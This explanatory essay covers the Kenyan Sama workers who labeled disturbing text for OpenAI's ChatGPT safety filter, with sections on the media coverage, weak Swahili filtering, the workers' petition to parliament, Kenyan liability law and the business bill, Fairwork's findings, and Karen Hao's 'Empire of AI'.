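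The word "willingly" in that statement is open to question, because a worker who doesn't know the client, has had little warning about the texts and sees no other job in a pandemic has not made much of a choice. Still, nobody forced the men to take the job, and some of their colleagues objected when Sama ended it.

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known how much of the fee went to the workers, and Sama said that it used a recognized living-wage formula. Fairwork later found gaps in this approach. Sama also said that it no longer took moderation projects and that they had never been a core part of its business. The latter claim is fair by headcount, since the Facebook contract employed about 200 people in Nairobi and *It's destroyed me completely* puts Sama's Kenyan workforce at more than 3,500.

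### How the Journal's account compares with Time's

| | Perrigo in Time, January 2023 | The Wall Street Journal's podcast, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Four, anonymous | Three, named and recorded |
| Main documents | Contracts, payslips, a billing document, internal messages | OpenAI's research paper |
| Pay | Salary, bonus and hourly pay by job | One range for the whole team |
| End of the contract | The image pilot in detail | A dispute over "a related project" |
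| Effects on workers | Recurring visions; all four "mentally scarred" | Nightmares, isolation, a broken marriage |
| Source of the passages | Apparently the darkest parts of the internet | The internet and AI systems |
| Other languages | Not discussed | Weaker filtering in Swahili |

The podcast confirmed Time's reporting on who employed the workers, what OpenAI paid, and how early the contract ended. The companies did not dispute these points with either outlet. Time gave more detail about what agents earned and why Sama broke with OpenAI.

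The podcast's main contribution was to let listeners hear the workers and to describe how the work affected their home lives. Perrigo acknowledged to CJR that later reporting had covered the personal consequences in much more detail. Two months before the podcast, Kantrowitz had reported the end of Okinyi's marriage, but only in a few sentences. The podcast, unlike Time, also mentioned the AI-written passages, so some of the text that distressed the workers may not have been written by a person.

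Hao expected demand for such labeling to grow, because users keep finding new ways to misuse chatbots and each filter update needs fresh examples. By late August, Perrigo was less certain. OpenAI had just published research in which GPT-4 moderated content about as well as people, and Perrigo told CJR that automation would not help the workers it replaced.

### Filtering in Swahili

Kairu's first language is Swahili. When Minoff asked whether he could use ChatGPT in Swahili, Hao said he could, but he would get more confused sentences and false information, and perhaps more of the abusive content he had helped keep out, because the filtering had been done in English. She slightly overstated this, since about 5% of the filter's training samples were in other languages, but the reasoning is sound. A filter that has learned to catch "Touch my bike again and I'll punch you" may have been trained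 on very few threats like the Swahili equivalent, "Ukigusa baiskeli yangu tena, nitakupiga ngumi".

The problem persists in many current filters. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested safety filters and general-purpose language models in ten African languages, including Swahili. They started with situations specific to each country and wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each situation, so that a filter could not succeed by reacting to the topic alone. Native speakers checked the labels and translations.

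Nearly half of the filters had an F-1 score of 53% or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Guessing would score around 50%, because the test has about equal numbers of each. The filters that were better at spotting harmful requests often had a wider performance gap between English and the African languages. General-purpose models did better than the specialized filters, but often their answers to harmful requests were unhelpful only because they were too garbled to use. That accidental protection will disappear as the models get better at the languages.

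Azime and colleagues name filters such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's newer filter does better outside English than the one the Nairobi workers helped to train. Hao's point therefore still holds for much of the field, though these results do not measure how far it holds for ChatGPT. The gap looks fixable, because the researchers' own small filters performed about as well as models up to 30 times their size after training on examples in African languages. As in Nairobi, producing those examples took people who could read and judge the requests.

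## What followed, from the petition to 2026

In May 2023, two months before the Journal podcast, more than 150 moderators who worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT resolved to register a Content Moderators Union. An earlier attempt to organize at Sama had failed, according to *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023). Daniel Motaung, a Facebook moderator there, started a group in 2019 to negotiate over pay and mental health care, but workers say Facebook and Sama ignored its demands, broke it up and forced him to leave Kenya. In July 2023, ITWeb Africa reported that the new union was still forming and that the four ChatGPT petitioners were among those involved.

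### The petition and parliament

Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya petitioned on behalf of their whole team. They complained about the lack of warning and counseling, and said Sama had hired them on temporary contracts and sent them home when the OpenAI project stopped, although they were already ill. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* adds their claim that Sama let them go without paying everything it owed. Sama says it gave full notice. Notice letters and final payslips would show which account is right.

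The four asked the National Assembly's Public Petitions Committee to investigate Sama and the other companies in Kenya that do such work for Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to examine the Ministry of Labour's role. They wanted the government to withdraw the licenses of companies that exploited young Kenyans. They also asked for a new law on outsourcing harmful technology work, and for protection of outsourced workers under the Employment Act. Their most specific request was to classify exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. Employers would then presumably have to measure and limit each worker's exposure to disturbing text, much as they do with dust or noise.

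OpenAI's reply to ITWeb Africa praised its annotators but offered no remedy. In May 2024, Sama told Wangari that it had left content moderation in March 2023, no longer worked with OpenAI, and "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI" (Wangari, 2024, *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*). That last statement fits the image pilot well enough, but not the text labeling, which ran for five months under three contracts.

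Wangari also spoke to Musa Nyandusi, the Labour Ministry's head of workplace safety, who acknowledged loopholes in the government's policy. Kings Korodi, another former worker on the project, told Wangari about dreaming of the abuse in the texts and buying whatever antidepressants were affordable.

The petition has no recorded outcome. The National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) has 102 entries up to early March 2026, and this petition is not among them, even as pending. The tracker covers petitions presented to the House, so the four may have filed theirs but never had it presented. The numbering for 2023 also skips more than two dozen petitions, so the list may be incomplete.

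Other petitions about technology did lead to committee reports. The Speaker presented one to ban TikTok in August 2023, and the House adopted a committee's report on it in February 2026. Delivery riders who work through apps asked for legal recognition in September 2024 and had a committee report five months later.

### Who answers for outsourced workers

Kenyan courts have gone further than parliament on whether a client company must answer for workers it hires through a contractor. Facebook moderators sued both Meta and Sama, and Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not trade there. The labor court rejected that argument in February 2023. In a later case brought by 183 moderators, the court reasoned that Meta had provided and controlled the "virtual workspace" in which they worked, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings.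 That reasoning could apply to other client companies. The Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024 that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, the news site Kenyans.co.ke reported.

These rulings are about whether a court can hear the claims, not whether Meta owes anyone money. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) still treated Meta's accountability as an open question in November 2026. The same reasoning would apply to OpenAI most easily if the labelers had worked in software that OpenAI ran. Nobody had tested this by July 2023, when Nairobi News noted that the four petitioners had not sued either company.

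A bill now before parliament could make such cases harder. Senator Aaron Cheruiyot sponsored it in November 2024, and Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Clauses 10 and 12 would count people who work for outsourcing companies, remotely or on site, as employees under employment and safety law. Clause 11 would make the outsourcing company responsible for any claim about a worker's contract. The company could not argue in its defense that someone else benefited from the work.

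Suppose a labeler whom Sama hired to work for a client such as OpenAI sues over unpaid wages. Under clause 11, Sama could not avoid liability by arguing that the labels went to OpenAI. This helps the labeler, but less so if the outsourcing company has closed or has no money, or if the client set the conditions that caused the harm. In those cases the labeler needs to be able to sue the client.

Tech workers fear that the bill would prevent this. Wanjiku (2025) reported in *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law* that they argue it places liability solely on the outsourcing company, even where the client supplies the tools and manages the work. However, the published text makes the outsourcing company responsible without barring claims against anyone else. Meta's lawyers could still cite it as evidence that parliament meant to limit such claims to the contractor. Adding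 a sentence that preserves the client's liability would remove the doubt.

Given the politics, the workers have some reason to be suspicious. Cheruiyot said publicly that the bill gathered changes industry had requested to make Kenya more attractive to investors. President William Ruto commented on the Meta lawsuits in December 2024, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*. The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* quotes him as saying that an outsourcing company had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble."

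The bill's supporters describe it as overdue recognition for a new kind of worker. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, said the current law assumes an appointment letter and a physical workplace, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. The bill would partly meet the petition's request for protection under the Employment Act, but it does not list harmful content as a hazard.

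The Senate passed the bill in August 2025. In June 2026 a High Court judge dismissed a challenge by 36 petitioners, including content moderators, because a bill is not yet law. *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill* (Lawi, 2026) gives the full reasoning. In July the bill was at second reading in the National Assembly, with debate due to resume on July 28 (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). It still needed that chamber's approval and the president's signature.

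### What researchers found at Sama

Muldoon and colleagues had visited Sama's centers before the four asked parliament to investigate the company. Sama had invited the researchers, arranged most of the interviews, and held those in its own meeting rooms, which probably made workers more guarded. The researchers therefore also interviewed current and former employees they found without the company's help.

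Managers said most employees had yearly contracts, but most workers reported contracts of one or three months, and some had been given one week. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay, sometimes for months. The working day lasted ten hours, including an hour of breaks. Software recorded whether each person was working, idle or on another website. Some who missed their targets stayed late or worked five or six hours on a Saturday without pay. One Kenyan payslip showed a basic salary 13% below Sama's own living-wage figure for 2022.

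In the most serious allegations, workers said managers demanded sex in return for jobs. Others said managers benched pregnant employees to avoid paying for maternity leave. Many of these accounts were about colleagues, so the number of cases is uncertain, but workers at more than one center described the same demands for sex.

Muldoon and colleagues blame much of this on competition. Clients can move a contract to another country to save a little money, and managers told the researchers that Sama had around 40,000 job applicants at any time. But the centers provided some of their better conditions because clients had asked for them. OpenAI could therefore have written counseling hours or a daily reading limit into its own contracts, which weakens its defense that it had left the workers' welfare to Sama.

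After seeing the findings, Sama raised pay, made 12-month contracts standard, acted against unpaid overtime and sexual harassment, and dropped its screen-monitoring software. As it made these changes between August and December 2023, its Fairwork score rose from zero to five out of ten. The score fell to three in Fairwork's 2025 assessment, which suggests that the improvement was hard to sustain.

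### From a labor story to "Empire of AI"

Hao returned to the Nairobi project in her book *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025. The book draws on about 300 interviews, including some with about 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives. Her account of the project again centers on Okinyi and the loss of his family, and does not mention Kairu.

The book also has a figure for Okinyi's workload. *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with Hao, gives it as a quota of 15,000 pieces of content a month. Over 21 or 22 shifts, that is about 700 a day, which Okinyi had told the Guardian was the maximum. Both figures come from Okinyi, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. A quota is a stronger claim because it would make 700 a normal day's workload.

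Hao places the project in the period when OpenAI was shifting from research models to consumer products. A text generator that produced hate speech would have been hard to sell, so commercial success depended on the filter. She also emphasizes the machine-written passages more than the podcast did, for instance in the Scientific American interview *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*.

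Hao's argument about empire predates her interviews in Kenya. From 2019 she reported for MIT Technology Review on companies that sought cheap labor or loosely protected data in poorer countries, such as the facial recognition firms that collected images of Black faces in South Africa. That work became a series called "AI Colonialism". Her book extends the idea from the industry as a whole to individual companies. Hao told Hendrix that each of the old empires claimed to be morally better than its rivals, and that AI companies now use the same claim to justify racing one another.

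Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires because, she argues, they take enormous amounts of labor, data, land, water and energy from places where people have the least power to refuse, and keep the profits and the decisions for themselves. In her view, they then justify the harm by a mission to benefit everyone. Hao recalls that when she was reporting the Nairobi story, OpenAI told the Journal that such work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity. In the passage of her book read on Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI*, she expressly denies that the companies match the violence of colonial rule.

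Kenya's business bill is better evidence for this view than the pay gap Hao usually cites. Kenya's president worries that lawsuits will drive an outsourcing company to Uganda, and a Kenyan senator promotes legal changes that the industry requested. Foreign companies can evidently influence Kenyan law without governing anyone. Hao makes a similar point with the British East India Company, which gained political power in India through trade.

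But Sama's workers applied for their jobs, whereas an empire takes what it wants by force. In the randomized trial, Sama's training and jobs substantially raised earnings. One manager put Sama's wages at 10 to 15% above the market rate for outsourcing work. Some employees used the money to study, pay off debts and support relatives. Kenya's government wanted these jobs too. In 2022 it adopted a ten-year plan that relied partly on online outsourcing, according to The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*. If clients respond to criticism by leaving, the workers lose their income without gaining anything in return.

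Ordinary economics explains much of the pay gap between OpenAI's researchers and Okinyi. Few people can do frontier AI research and rich companies compete for them, while Sama had thousands of applicants for each project. Hao was therefore wrong to tell Hendrix that only a "purely ideological" reason explains why the researchers earn millions while Okinyi's work was worth $2 an hour. One can still think the gap unjust, but it could arise without anyone believing that others are inferior.

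The reply is much weaker on the harm. The trial, which ran from 2017 to 2020, measured how a job at Sama affected people's earnings. It did not measure how months of reading about child abuse affected their health. Workers who earn more than their neighbors still deserve a warning about the material and a competent counselor. Complaints about the lack of these do not depend on the word "empire", and they would be valid even if every economic argument for the jobs were right.

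### Hao's forecast and the work in 2026

In 2023, Hao predicted that this kind of labeling would remain necessary and would grow. The first prediction has held up reasonably well. OpenAI still runs trained filters, and the tests in African languages show that new examples, checked by people, can considerably improve such a filter.

The growth is harder to establish. A small model like the Nairobi filter has to learn each category from examples, but a more capable one such as GPT-4 can label text using a written description of the category. New kinds of misuse may therefore require more labeling without creating more work for people. A count of the people who label text for safety filters would show whether their work has grown, but the evidence from Kenya covers online work more broadly.

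Much of that evidence points to decline. The Next Web reports that Scale AI, a large supplier of labeled data, has ended some of its Kenyan operations and that Sama has cut back. Amazon scheduled Mechanical Turk, its 21-year-old marketplace for small online tasks, to close on September 30, 2026. In July 2026, leading AI models could complete 16% of the jobs in an index of online freelance work, up from 2.5% in October 2025.

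The disturbing work has continued, however. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* (2026) profiles Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day in Kenya labeling pornographic video frame by frame, then worked a second job writing sexual messages while posing as a chatbot. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder and eventually quit. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health care and for an end to strict nondisclosure agreements. The association's president, Joan Kinyua, has campaigned against the business bill.

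Some of these workers have less security than the OpenAI team had at Sama, where agents at least had a monthly salary. Hao told Scientific American about Winnie, a Kenyan who found work through Remotasks, Scale AI's online platform. Winnie never knew who the client was, and when Hao met her she had been waiting months for a task. When tasks arrived, she would work for up to 22 hours straight to feed her children.

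A job at an established company offers only limited protection from this. In April 2026, Sama gave notice to 1,108 people, about a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork had counted the year before. Meta had ended what Sama called a "major engagement" at its Nairobi office, according to a news report quoted in the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *AI and the exploitation of Kenyan workers*. Sama had stopped moderating Facebook posts three years earlier, but it still labeled data for Meta's AI systems, including footage from Meta's camera glasses.
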